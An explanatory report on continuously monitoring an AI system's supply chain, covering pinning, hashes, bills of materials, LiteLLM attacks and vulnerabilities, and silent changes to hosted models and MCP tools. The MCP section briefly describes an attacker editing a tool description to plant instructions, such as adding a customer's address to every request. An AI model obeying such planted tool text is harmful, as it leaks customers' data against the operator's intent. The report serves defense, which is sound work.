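# Continuous monitoring of AI supply chains: detecting model updates and new vulnerabilities after deployment

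## What an AI system depends on and why its assessment goes out of date

The AI supply chain of a deployed system is everything the system depends on that other people make or run: model weights, datasets, software packages, serving software, hosted models and tools. Each of these is a component. Monitoring the supply chain means detecting when a component changes or someone finds a flaw in one while the system is in use, then checking whether the evaluation used to approve the system still holds.

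That evaluation describes the system as it was on the day of the tests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards agency NIST that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, argues that testing before release needs to be followed by repeated testing after it. Most of the reasons it gives concern the model itself: its outputs vary from run to run, and real users do things that testers didn't think of. But workshop participants also complained that vendors release new versions faster than customers can check them, and that customers can't see much of what is inside the components they buy. The paper lists how often to monitor as an open question.

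### The components

A package is code that developers publish under a name and version number for others to install. Much AI software uses Python packages, which mostly come from a public site called PyPI. If an assistant's code calls package A, and A calls package B, then A is a direct dependency and B is a transitive one. The operator runs B without having chosen it, and often without knowing it's there.

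Model weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in large files. When a developer publishes these files, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it using serving software, which loads the weights onto graphics processors (GPUs) and answers requests. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and the customer sends text to a network address, called an endpoint, and gets text back. An agent tool is a program or outside service that a model can call by writing a structured request, for instance to look up an order.

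Two more terms come from ordinary software security. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2026-42208, is the public name of one disclosed vulnerability.

A matching hash shows that the operator has the model file it approved, but not how the developer trained the model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains why hashes prove less about weights than about code. An outsider can often rebuild ordinary software from its source and compare hashes, and a mismatch reveals tampering. Nobody can do this with a trained model, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights. The order in which GPUs finish their work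 varies, and small rounding differences compound over millions of steps.

### How large the supply chain is

Cesarano and Monperrus also tried to count the code that AI systems depend on. They listed the jobs that software does in building and running an AI system, had a language model propose open-source projects for each job, and kept only projects whose production use they could confirm in a primary source such as an engineering blog. This left 48 projects, and they examined one released version of each. They used each programming language's package manager to trace the projects' dependencies, and counted lines of code, excluding comments, blank lines and generated files.

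The 48 projects declare 4,664 packages directly, and following the dependencies all the way down gives 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code. The packages they depend on contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many, for a total of about 392 million.

These figures overstate what most operators depend on, but they also leave some dependencies out. The stack covers data collection and training as well as serving, so a company that only runs a support assistant needs a fraction of it. The dependency graph omits GPU drivers, operating system calls and the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects, even though a driver update can change a model's numerical output. It also covers only code, so weights, datasets and hosted models would add to the total. The exact total hardly matters for monitoring. If each of the 11,508 packages had one release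 a year, there would be about 32 releases a day, and even a tenth of that is more than a small team will read by hand.

### An example system

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) uses a customer-service chatbot to show how the model's provider, the application's developer and the user each control different components. In a similar, hypothetical assistant for an online shop, an open-weight model on the shop's own servers handles routine questions, and a hosted model handles the hard ones. The serving engine is vLLM, a widely used open-source program. The assistant reaches the models through LiteLLM, a gateway package that gives programs one format for calling many different models. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* describes how companies use LiteLLM to manage keys and costs centrally and to route traffic.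 LiteLLM is a valuable target because it stores the keys to the company's paid model accounts.

| Component | Who can change it | What the shop can hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | The shop, by downloading other weights | The exact files, by hash |
| Serving engine (vLLM) | Its maintainers, through new releases | The exact version, by hash |
| Gateway package (LiteLLM) | Its maintainers, through new releases | The exact version, by hash |
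| Hosted model | The provider, at any time | The model name in the request |
| Order-lookup tool, an open-source program on the shop's servers | Its maintainers, through new releases | The exact version, by hash |
| Refund tool, a service of a payment company | The payment company, at any time | The shop's own description of the tool |

### Three ways the risk changes

Suppose the shop approved this assistant in March 2026 with version 1.81.16 of the gateway. The risk can change afterwards because a component changes, people learn something new about an unchanged component, or attackers start to exploit a flaw that was already public. All three happened to LiteLLM within the year.

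**A component changes.** In March 2026 attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that they compromised Trivy, a security scanner, which LiteLLM's automated build process then installed. The releases were on PyPI for only 40 minutes. The 2,500 figure is one security company's reconstruction of who was exposed, not a count of confirmed victims. The shop's assistant depended on Trivy even though Trivy wouldn't appear on any list of what the assistant runs.

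A second attack followed on 21 October. LiteLLM reported that its own release pipeline had built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that this version was on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Checking the publisher's signature does little against an attack like this, because the publisher's own system signed the malicious file. Pinning, which means installing only the exact file whose hash the shop recorded at approval, does help. With the gateway pinned to 1.81.16, neither attack would have reached the assistant through the LiteLLM package.

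Most component changes are not attacks. For example, a provider may swap the model behind an endpoint, or a new version of the serving engine may do its arithmetic in a different order. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) states that risks from separate suppliers can interact in an AI system in ways that are hard to deduce. Cesarano and Monperrus give an example. Many assistants search a company's documents using an index built by a specific model, which converts each passage into numbers. If the operator updates that model but keeps the old index, searches return worse passages without any error, and the assistant keeps giving plausible answers.

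The shop can detect a component change by comparing the system with a record. For files, it needs a list of components with their versions and hashes (a bill of materials), and it has to compare that list with what is running. The shop has no file to hash for the hosted model, so it has to compare the model's current outputs with earlier ones.

**Knowledge about an unchanged component can change.** On 20 April 2026, LiteLLM's maintainers published an advisory about the flaw later numbered CVE-2026-42208. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* reports that in versions from 1.81.16 up to but not including 1.83.7, an outsider without a valid key could read the gateway's database, including the credentials it manages. The shop's copy had not changed, so every hash still matched and every behavioral test would have given the same result as in March. The approval had rested on a false belief about the gateway,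 which testing for change could not have revealed.

The shop has to match its list of installed versions against newly published vulnerabilities. Transitive dependencies, the packages that other packages rely on, make this harder. LiteLLM and vLLM both contain Starlette, a package for building web services, as do many programs that offer tools to models. In 2026 an audit of vLLM found a flaw in Starlette that could let outsiders past access controls, so one disclosure affected three or more rows of the shop's table. OSTIF, which managed the audit, reports in *BADHOST* (2026) that operators were slow to install the fix. It also warns that listing the packages installed on a server is not enough, because AI software often includes its own copies.

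A version match also doesn't show whether a flaw matters. OSTIF advises operators to treat the administrative functions of any directly reachable LiteLLM or vLLM server as exposed, but LiteLLM says the bypass in its product affects only deployments that meet three conditions. The shop would have to check its configuration to find out which description fits.

**Attackers' use of a known flaw changes.** The security company Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit CVE-2026-42208 early on 26 April, according to Clark's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026). The shop now had less time to respond, although neither the gateway nor the published description of the flaw had changed that morning. On 8 May, the US cyber agency CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, with a due date of 11 May. In September it added seven more flaws, including ones in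 LiteLLM and Starlette, as eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports.

The check for this is to follow reports of attacks and move the flaws being exploited to the front of the repair queue. Unlike the other checks, it also raises the question of whether somebody has already got in, which the shop can answer only from its own logs. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, recommend that anyone who ran an affected gateway within reach of an untrusted network review the database's query history.

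### From event to repair

Whichever way the risk changes, the time the system spends exposed has the same parts:

$$T_{\text{event to repair}} = T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{repair}}$$

Detection delay is the time between a change or disclosure and the operator learning of it. Decision time is how long the operator then takes to establish whether the system is affected and what to do. Repair time covers making, testing and deploying the fix. Separating them is useful because different measures shorten each one. For example, faster testing shortens repair time but does not help the operator learn of a change sooner.

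CVE-2026-42208 shows how much can hang on detection alone. The advisory appeared on LiteLLM's own repository page on 20 April at 21:14 UTC. GitHub's global advisory database, which feeds many automatic alerts, listed it on 24 April at 16:17. The CVE record followed on 8 May at 03:38, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026). Say the shop needs 24 hours to decide and 12 to repair, and reads its chosen source the moment something appears there:

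| Source the shop follows | Detection delay | Repair finished | Relative to the first observed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's repository page | 0 | 22 April, 09:14 | 3 days 19 hours before |
| GitHub's global database | 3 days 19 hours | 26 April, 04:17 | 7 minutes before |
| CVE record | 17 days 6 hours | 9 May, 15:38 | 13 days 11 hours after |

Every row includes the same 36 hours of work. The example covers only one flaw, and the attack time is when Sysdig first saw an attempt, so someone else may have been attacked earlier. Sysdig saw no sign that this attacker used any stolen keys. Still, Clark concludes that operators who relied on CVE-based alerts or the KEV catalog would have learned of the flaw too late.

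This example counts time from disclosure, but the flaw existed before then. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites a finding that disclosure through vulnerability databases can take up to 392 days, and notes that developers often discuss a problem on public project pages before anyone files it formally. An operator who reads those pages can sometimes start responding earlier.

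For malicious releases, 36 hours is far too long. Martin reports that in October the attacker was trying out stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. An operator can't realistically detect, decide and repair faster than that, so the better defense is to avoid installing the release. Repair also takes longer than reinstalling a package. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed 1.107.0 on an internet-connected computer to change every password and access key that the machine could reach.

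Repairs can also make an assessment out of date, because installing a fixed version changes a component. If the shop updates vLLM to remove the Starlette flaw, the new release may also include different numerical code, which Cesarano and Monperrus point out can alter a model's results even when the weights are the same. The update fixes the security problem, but the shop ran its March behavioral tests on a serving engine it no longer uses.

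## Recording what is deployed and noticing when a component changes

The shop's list of components, versions and hashes is an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable file that extends the software bill of materials (SBOM). The shop also needs to record where each component came from and make a new record at every deployment.

### Making the record

SBOM generators can list the packages by reading the package managers' data inside a container image, a file that bundles an application with the software it needs. This finds transitive dependencies as well as direct ones. The generators can miss code that has been copied into a program, and anything the application loads only while it runs. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that addresses the gap in what is recorded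 at runtime. It lists the installed packages before a job starts, logs which packages and model files the job loads, and hashes the outputs at the end.

Hosted models and remote tools install nothing on the shop's servers, so a generator that reads installed packages won't find them. The shop has to get them from its gateway settings and its list of permitted tools. It should also list the programs that build the assistant. It can't see its suppliers' build programs, however, such as the scanner attackers used to reach LiteLLM in March.

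Each file of an open-weight model needs its own hash. Besides the weights, the download includes configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes. A change to either can alter the model's answers even if the weights stay the same.

The build process should produce a new record automatically each time the shop deploys. Comparing it with the previous record gives a list of components added, removed or changed, which someone can check against the intended change. If an engineer meant to update only the gateway and the comparison also shows a new version of Starlette, the shop learns of the second change before it reaches customers. Radanliev and colleagues cite research showing that generators often produce different lists from the same input. Both records should therefore come from the same version of the same generator, or some of the differences will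 come from the generator rather than from changes to the components.

Nothing should change between deployments. A scheduled program can recompute the hashes on the server and compare them with the record, and a mismatch means something altered the files outside the normal process. This check only covers files on disk. A program that started before an update keeps running the old code until someone restarts it, so the shop should also record which container image each running process started from.

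Part of the shop's record might look like this. Apart from LiteLLM's version number, the values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Component | Version | Origin | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway (LiteLLM) | 1.81.16 | PyPI | 5e0b… |
| Open-weight model | Commit 7d41… | The developer's page on Hugging Face | One per file: weights a2f6…, tokenizer 90cc…, configuration 3b17… |
| Hosted model | The model name in the request and the name in the response | The provider's own endpoint | None |
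| Order-lookup tool | 2.3.0 | The project's GitHub page | Code d93f…, tool definition 11c8… |
| Refund tool | None published | The payment company's endpoint | Tool definition c27a… |

The entry for the hosted model is the least complete. The shop can record everything on its own side of the connection, such as its instructions to the model and its settings for randomness and answer length. It can't record the weights, the numerical precision at which the provider runs them, any instructions the provider adds, the safety filters, or the rules that decide which model handles a request. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that a provider can change any of these without changing the model's public name.

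### SPDX and CycloneDX

SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used SBOM formats, now have entries for AI models. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 against a list of fields they wanted a model's record to contain. The table groups their results, which describe the formats as of October 2025.

| What the operator wants to record | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
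|---|---|---|
| Model name, identifier, version and license | Yes | Yes |
| Hash of every model file | No | Yes |
| List of all files, including compiled programs | No | Yes |
| The base model from which the developer derived this one | Yes | No |
| Benchmarks, scores and training data cutoff | Yes | No |
| Signatures for the release | No | No |
| Numerical precision and add-on weights | No | No |
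| Rules for loading files safely, and results of tests on the running model | No | No |

Of the 26 fields Nathanson and colleagues compared in detail, they found a counterpart for nine in SPDX and seven in CycloneDX. That doesn't support so large a gap as they conclude, with SPDX fitting AI records well and CycloneDX hardly at all. The formats mostly cover different things. SPDX can record more about how a model was made and how it scored, while CycloneDX has more ways to identify files.

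They may also have been too strict about hashes in SPDX. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) compared the same two formats in *TAIBOM* and noted that SPDX can store a checksum, or hash, for any file. They object that neither format ties a model's weights to the data and code that produced them in a way that anyone can verify.

Either format works for noticing changes if the organization records a hash for every file. The organization will need custom fields for the rest. Radanliev and colleagues added some to CycloneDX 1.5, including hashes of the model and the container image, the numerical precision, and whether the model runs on a GPU.

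### What the pilots found

Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran three pilots. In the first, called Smurf, they designed an AIBOM with ten categories of information, from training data and test results to hardware and ethical concerns. They found that completing a record didn't mean they understood the model's security. Many entries relied on statements by the publisher that outsiders couldn't verify, and filling in the records by hand was unsustainable at scale. These are the team's judgments from doing the work, and the paper gives no figures for hours or errors.

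The second pilot applied the AIBOM to the laboratory's internal language-model platform and to Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions could not be answered because the publisher had never released the information. The team recommends giving each entry a source and a level of confidence, and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. It also recommends separate questions for the developer, who controls the training data, and the deployer, who controls the serving software and its updates. The shop is a deployer, so it can skip much of the original form.

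In the third pilot, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), the team replaced most of the form with automatic checks. Its 41 fields include hashes, results of scans for unsafe file formats, and tests on the running model. The team tried it on a compressed version of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The loader accepted the genuine file and blocked two others, one in a format that can contain executable code and one a copy in which the team had altered a single byte. A hash check should always catch an altered byte, so the test mainly shows that the loader enforced the rule. The tests on the running model were much weaker. With 30 items, a probe for contaminated training data scored 0.646 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team treats such probes as a way to decide what to examine more closely.

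Radanliev and colleagues report better figures for automation, with 98.7% fidelity in reproducing a workflow and 63% less manual oversight. They ran a decision-tree model that predicts cancer outcomes in a simulated research environment. Their figures probably don't apply to the shop's assistant, because it uses a hosted model and remote tools, which are the hardest parts to record.

Automation also needs data, which is often missing. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. More than half of the license entries were empty, as were more than half of the entries for how the developer had derived the model from an earlier one. The researchers trained classifiers to guess missing entries from the model's configuration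 file and tags. They were right 97.7% of the time for the type of model and 91.3% for the task it performs. Guesses this accurate help with searching, but the shop should label them as guesses, especially for licenses.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who build on them. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. The paper also notes that AIBOMs are not yet widely adopted or supported by tools.

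### Moving aliases and pins

A record describes the system as it was on the day the record was written. Pinning each component to a specific version keeps the system matching the record. Without a pin, a component's name is often an alias that its owner can point to a new version at any time.

| Component | Moving alias | Pin |
|---|---|---|
| Package | `litellm`, with no version | `litellm==1.81.16`, plus the file's hash |
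| Model on Hugging Face | The branch `main` | The full commit identifier |
| Hosted model | `gpt-4o` | `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` |

A package's version number alone doesn't determine the file's contents or the versions of the package's own dependencies, which may be specified only as a range. Python's installer, pip, has a mode that addresses both problems by refusing to install any package, including transitive dependencies, unless its hash is on the operator's list.

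A Hugging Face model page is a repository, a folder that keeps the history of every change. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) explains that each saved set of changes is a commit, a branch is a line of successive commits, and a tag is a label such as "v1.0" that the owner attaches to one commit. Software that requests a model by name alone normally gets the latest commit on the main branch. An owner can also move a tag to another commit, so the only reliable way to specify a fixed version is to use the commit identifier, which the system computes from the repository's contents.

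Once the shop has downloaded a particular commit, its copy stays the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes this as the main advantage of open weights for anyone who needs repeatable results, but warns that the publisher may still update or withdraw the model. The shop should therefore keep its own copy of the files, since it can't use a commit identifier to download them again after the publisher deletes the repository.

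Providers of hosted models call a fixed version a snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often developers fail to use one. The researchers wrote a program that flags model calls with no fixed version and ran it on 692 open-source projects with 171,194 Python files. It flagged at least one call in 381 projects, or 55%. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged calls by hand, and about 87% did lack a fixed version. The program reads one file at a time, so it can wrongly flag a call whose settings are in another file, and one wrong flag is enough to count a project. It also misses some real cases, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

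*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, found the problem in 72 of 200 projects (36%). The two studies used different samples and versions of the program, so the increase doesn't show that developers have become more careless. The earlier study found 2,472 unpinned calls in those projects, an average of about 34 per project, and Mahmoudi and colleagues suggest that developers copy an alias from one call to the next. If the shop keeps the model's name in one configuration file, it has only one place to check.

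### What a hosted-model pin covers

Developers can pin a model version only if the provider allows it. Abraham and Bucknall used public documentation and ordinary requests to score nine companies that sell access to their own models. One person scored the companies and a second checked the evidence.

| What the provider offers | Providers, of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
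| Public release notes | 8 |
| Documentation of a name that customers can pin | 5 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias currently means | 2 |
| Notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the model they reach is the one the provider evaluated | 0 |

Over 19 months, the Chinese developer DeepSeek documented ten releases under the same alias, `deepseek-chat`, or about one every two months. A customer who tested the model once and kept using that alias would soon have been relying on tests of an earlier model.

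A date in a model's name is a useful but unreliable sign of whether the name refers to a fixed snapshot. From its Claude 4.6 generation onward, Anthropic documents undated names that also refer to fixed snapshots. The shop has to read each provider's documentation to find out which names the provider can switch to a different snapshot.

Even a proper snapshot name is a weaker pin than a hash. The response to a request usually includes a model name, but the provider fills it in, and the customer has no file to check it against. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available, which Abraham and Bucknall treat as proof that stronger pins are feasible. Customers of such a service still have to trust the company to run the version it names, unless they can obtain the files and run them themselves.

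The same OpenAI model can also respond differently on Microsoft's Azure than on OpenAI's own service, because Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's service doesn't. A pinned version stops working when the host retires it, and hosts can retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. The shop's record should therefore include the host and the announced retirement date, so the shop knows when it must have a tested replacement ready.

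### How well Hugging Face versions describe changes

Ordinary packages usually have version numbers that give some idea of how much has changed. Hugging Face has no official version numbering for models, and publishers rarely mark a stable version. Castaño and colleagues found more than 200,000 commits across more than 50,000 models but only about 1,200 tagged releases, so fewer than 3% of the models had one.

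Publishers put version information in the model's name. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) found 148 different naming practices among 52,227 language models. It also found that 40.87% of changes to weight files were not reflected in either the model's name or its documentation. Where names distinguished major from minor versions, major versions had more types of change on average (31 against 10). But when the researchers sorted the changes into nine categories, they found no significant difference between major and minor versions. They suspect that publishers often choose version numbers arbitrarily.

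An operator who waits for a new version number will miss many changes to the weights. Comparing file hashes finds all of them, but it also finds changes that don't matter, such as a corrected typo in the documentation. It therefore helps to compare the weights, tokenizer and configuration separately from the other files.

Many models on Hugging Face also have a repository on GitHub, where developers keep the training code and fix errors. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared the timing of commits on the two sites for 325 families of models, which included 904 models on Hugging Face. In the most common of eight patterns, at 39.4%, activity on the two sites barely overlapped, often because it continued on one after stopping on the other. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face.

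One example is an Indonesian language model whose Hugging Face page appeared on 23 June 2020. During July and August, its developers changed the base model in their GitHub code, corrected model names and added a training script. The Hugging Face version stayed the same until 22 September, when it received only some of these changes. Someone who downloaded the model from Hugging Face in August would have found code on GitHub that did not match it.

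The study measured when commits happened and didn't trace individual changes from one site to the other, so the 15.82-day figure is rough. If a developer announces a fix on GitHub, the shop shouldn't assume that the files on Hugging Face contain it. It should check whether the hashes of those files have changed.

### What hashes and signatures establish

If the shop recorded a file's hash at approval, a later match means that the file hasn't changed and the tests from that day still apply. The file may still have been unsafe to begin with, because the hash will also match if someone trained a hidden behavior into a model before the shop downloaded it.

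A digital signature adds information about where a file came from. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. The check can't show whether the publisher was honest or whether its release system signed a malicious file, as LiteLLM's did in October in the second of the year's two attacks.

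*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that model publishers on Hugging Face made limited use of commit signing. Without signatures, an attacker can make a commit under a maintainer's name or rewrite the history to hide one. The paper also notes that any member of an organization with write permission can modify all of that organization's models, so an attacker who steals one such account can do the same. These findings are more than three years old, and the share of signed commits may have changed.

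Some older formats for model weights, including Python's pickle, can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads the file. Others, such as safetensors, hold only numbers and descriptions of them. Refusing formats that can contain code removes one way for an attacker to take over a server, but it does not prevent harmful behavior that the weights produce.

Safronov and colleagues extend signing to the whole history of a model in their Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM). Each dataset, training program, set of weights and configuration file gets a signed record that includes its hash and links to the records of whatever went into it. If someone swaps a training dataset after signing, its hash no longer matches the one in the record, and the links identify every model that depends on it. A shop could also follow the links from its model back to the data.

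The TAIBOM paper cautions that "trusted" in the name doesn't mean "secure". The system depends on data providers and signing authorities being trustworthy, and even a careful publisher can unknowingly sign a poisoned dataset. There is no procedure yet for revoking signatures when a component turns out to be bad, and signing datasets of many terabytes is still slow. Signing only samples of the data would be faster but could miss changes in the rest. The shop also can't apply TAIBOM by itself, because the developer has to create the records during training.

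### Agent tools that change after approval

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the application that uses them. The server sends the client a definition of each tool, containing its name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The client adds these definitions to the text the model reads.

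A server's owner can therefore change how the assistant behaves by editing a tool's description. Suppose the refund tool's description reads "Refunds an order. Ask the customer to confirm the amount first." If the payment company deletes the second sentence, the assistant may start issuing refunds without asking, even though the shop has changed nothing. An attacker could also edit the description to add instructions, such as to include the customer's address in every request.

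According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, the protocol has no built-in way to verify that a definition is unchanged, and clients didn't alert users when one changed. The shop can add this check itself:

1. At approval, request the definitions from the server and store the full text.
2. Convert each definition to a standard form, for instance by sorting its fields and removing extra spaces, and hash the result.
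3. At every connection, repeat the conversion and compare the hashes.
4. If a hash differs, block the tool and show a reviewer the old and new text side by side.

Step 2 needs care because preparing text differently before hashing can produce false reports of a change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared descriptions from an MCP registry with hashes his own scanner had stored. The scanner had removed leading and trailing spaces before hashing, but the comparison had not, so it falsely reported 34 of 781 descriptions as changed.

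The shop should always compare the current definition with the approved one. *MCP-38* warns of servers that change in small steps, none of which looks alarming. If a reviewer sees only the latest edit, the description can move far from what the shop approved without anyone noticing. The shop can also give the model its own stored description instead of the server's, so that an edit has no effect on the model until someone accepts it.

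### How often tool servers change

Two studies measured changes in the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the version histories of all 21,643 servers in the August 2026 registry and compared consecutive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Of these 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network addresses, and 40.6% had done so silently, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. The remote address of 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same registry name, and the protocol doesn't notify existing clients when this happens.

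The 51.1% excludes servers with only one version. When those are included, about 21% of the registry had a recorded change. Many silent changes are probably harmless rewording, and a move to a new host may only mean the owner changed hosting companies. Kraishan couldn't distinguish these from attacks without running or contacting the servers, which the study didn't do.

He also found that servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious security weakness in their code. An automatic scanner identified these weaknesses, and only 56% of the alerts he checked by hand were correct. Larger and older code bases also had higher odds, and they have probably had more time to change, so the changes themselves may explain little of the association.

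Bharti followed the registry for 89 days from 30 April 2026, using 120 saved copies. He hashed each server's whole entry and, separately, its description. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, but only 3.3% of descriptions did. An operator using ten servers picked at random would have about a 72% chance of seeing at least one changed entry in a month, and about a 29% chance of seeing a changed description:

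$$1-(1-0.119)^{10}\approx 0.72 \qquad 1-(1-0.033)^{10}\approx 0.29$$

The same formula goes badly wrong if it compounds a daily rate over time. In a typical day 1.465% of entries changed, which would suggest that 35.8% change within 30 days:

$$1-(1-0.01465)^{30}\approx 0.358$$

The true figure was a third of that, because the same servers changed repeatedly. Among servers that Bharti could follow over at least ten intervals, three quarters never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes.

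Bharti tested watching only that active group by ranking servers on their past changes and rechecking the top 5%. This caught only about 20% of the later description changes among servers already in the registry. It could not catch any among new arrivals, which accounted for roughly half of all description changes. He recommends rechecking a server whenever its hash changes and periodically sweeping the whole registry. A team with only a few tools can compare every definition at every connection with almost no effort.

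Neither study measured how often the tool definitions that the model reads change, because the registry doesn't store them. The registry's description is only a summary of at most 100 characters. An operator who monitors only the registry could therefore miss an important change to the definitions, and so has to collect them from the server itself.

### When the description stays the same

A tool's definition is text, separate from the program that runs when the tool is called. The order-lookup tool runs on the shop's own servers, so the shop can pin its code, dependencies and definition. The refund tool runs on the payment company's computers, so the company can replace the program without changing the definition it sends.

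| What changes | Order-lookup tool, on the shop's servers | Refund tool, run by the payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Description or accepted inputs | Definition hash | Definition hash |
| Network address | The shop controls it | Comparison with the recorded host |
| Code, with the same description | File hash | The shop can't see it |
| A package the tool depends on | File hash | The shop can't see it |

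Suppose the payment company changes how it handles partial refunds, so that a request to return €40 of a €100 order now cancels the whole order. The definition, the host and the hash are unchanged, and the assistant makes the same request as before. Reading the server's public source code may not reveal the change either, because the company may be running a different version from the one it publishes.

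The shop can find some of these changes by testing the tool. If the payment company offers a test account, a scheduled program can make the €40 refund there each day and check that €60 remains. This covers only the cases someone thought to test, and a malicious server could treat test accounts differently. For a tool that moves money, the shop is safer keeping the important limits in its own code, such as a maximum refund per order and a rule that any larger amount needs a person's approval. Those limits still apply to the assistant's requests after the payment company changes its program, but they can't stop the program from mishandling a request within them.

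## Detecting that a hosted model has changed

The shop has no file to hash for the hosted model that answers its hard questions, so it can detect a change only by reading the provider's announcements or testing the model's answers.

### What providers announce

OpenAI's *Changelog* records when the company points a moving alias to a new model. OpenAI introduced the alias `chat-latest` on 28 May 2026 and pointed it to new models on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. OpenAI recommends its other models for production use.

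The changelog also reports changes that comparing model names would miss because the names stay the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Three days later it announced that it had fixed an image encoding bug that made both models worse at understanding images, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

The notice customers get before a snapshot retires varies by provider and model type. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialized variants and image generators, and possibly only two weeks for previews. It gave three months' notice for the GPT-4o snapshot in the earlier table of pins, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down on 14 January 2027, so the shop shouldn't count on six. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for public models. OpenAI also includes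 a `shutdown_date` field in its machine-readable list of models, which a scheduled program can check daily.

### Unannounced changes in 2025

The chatbot Grok misbehaved on the social network X three times in 2025 after changes to its system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the user's message. In February, Grok briefly withheld results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that a cofounder of xAI, Grok's developer, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

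On 14 May someone made another unauthorized change, which directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement in which xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

On 7 July an update to separate code that feeds the Grok bot brought back a set of old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the instructions to find what had caused the behavior, and Willison (2025) quotes its finding that three lines were responsible, including one that told the bot to reply to posts just like a human. By then xAI had been promising for nearly two months to publish its prompts. A published prompt helps outsiders only if it contains everything the provider's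 code adds.

These incidents involved the bot on X, so companies using xAI's models through an endpoint may have noticed nothing. Anthropic's problems that summer did reach endpoint customers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the software and hardware that serve its Claude models:

| Start | Fault | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse answers | From 4 September |
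| 25 August | A wrong setting on servers using Google's TPU chips | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| 25 August | New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

The first bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Some customers were affected much more than others, because once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later requests tended to go there too.

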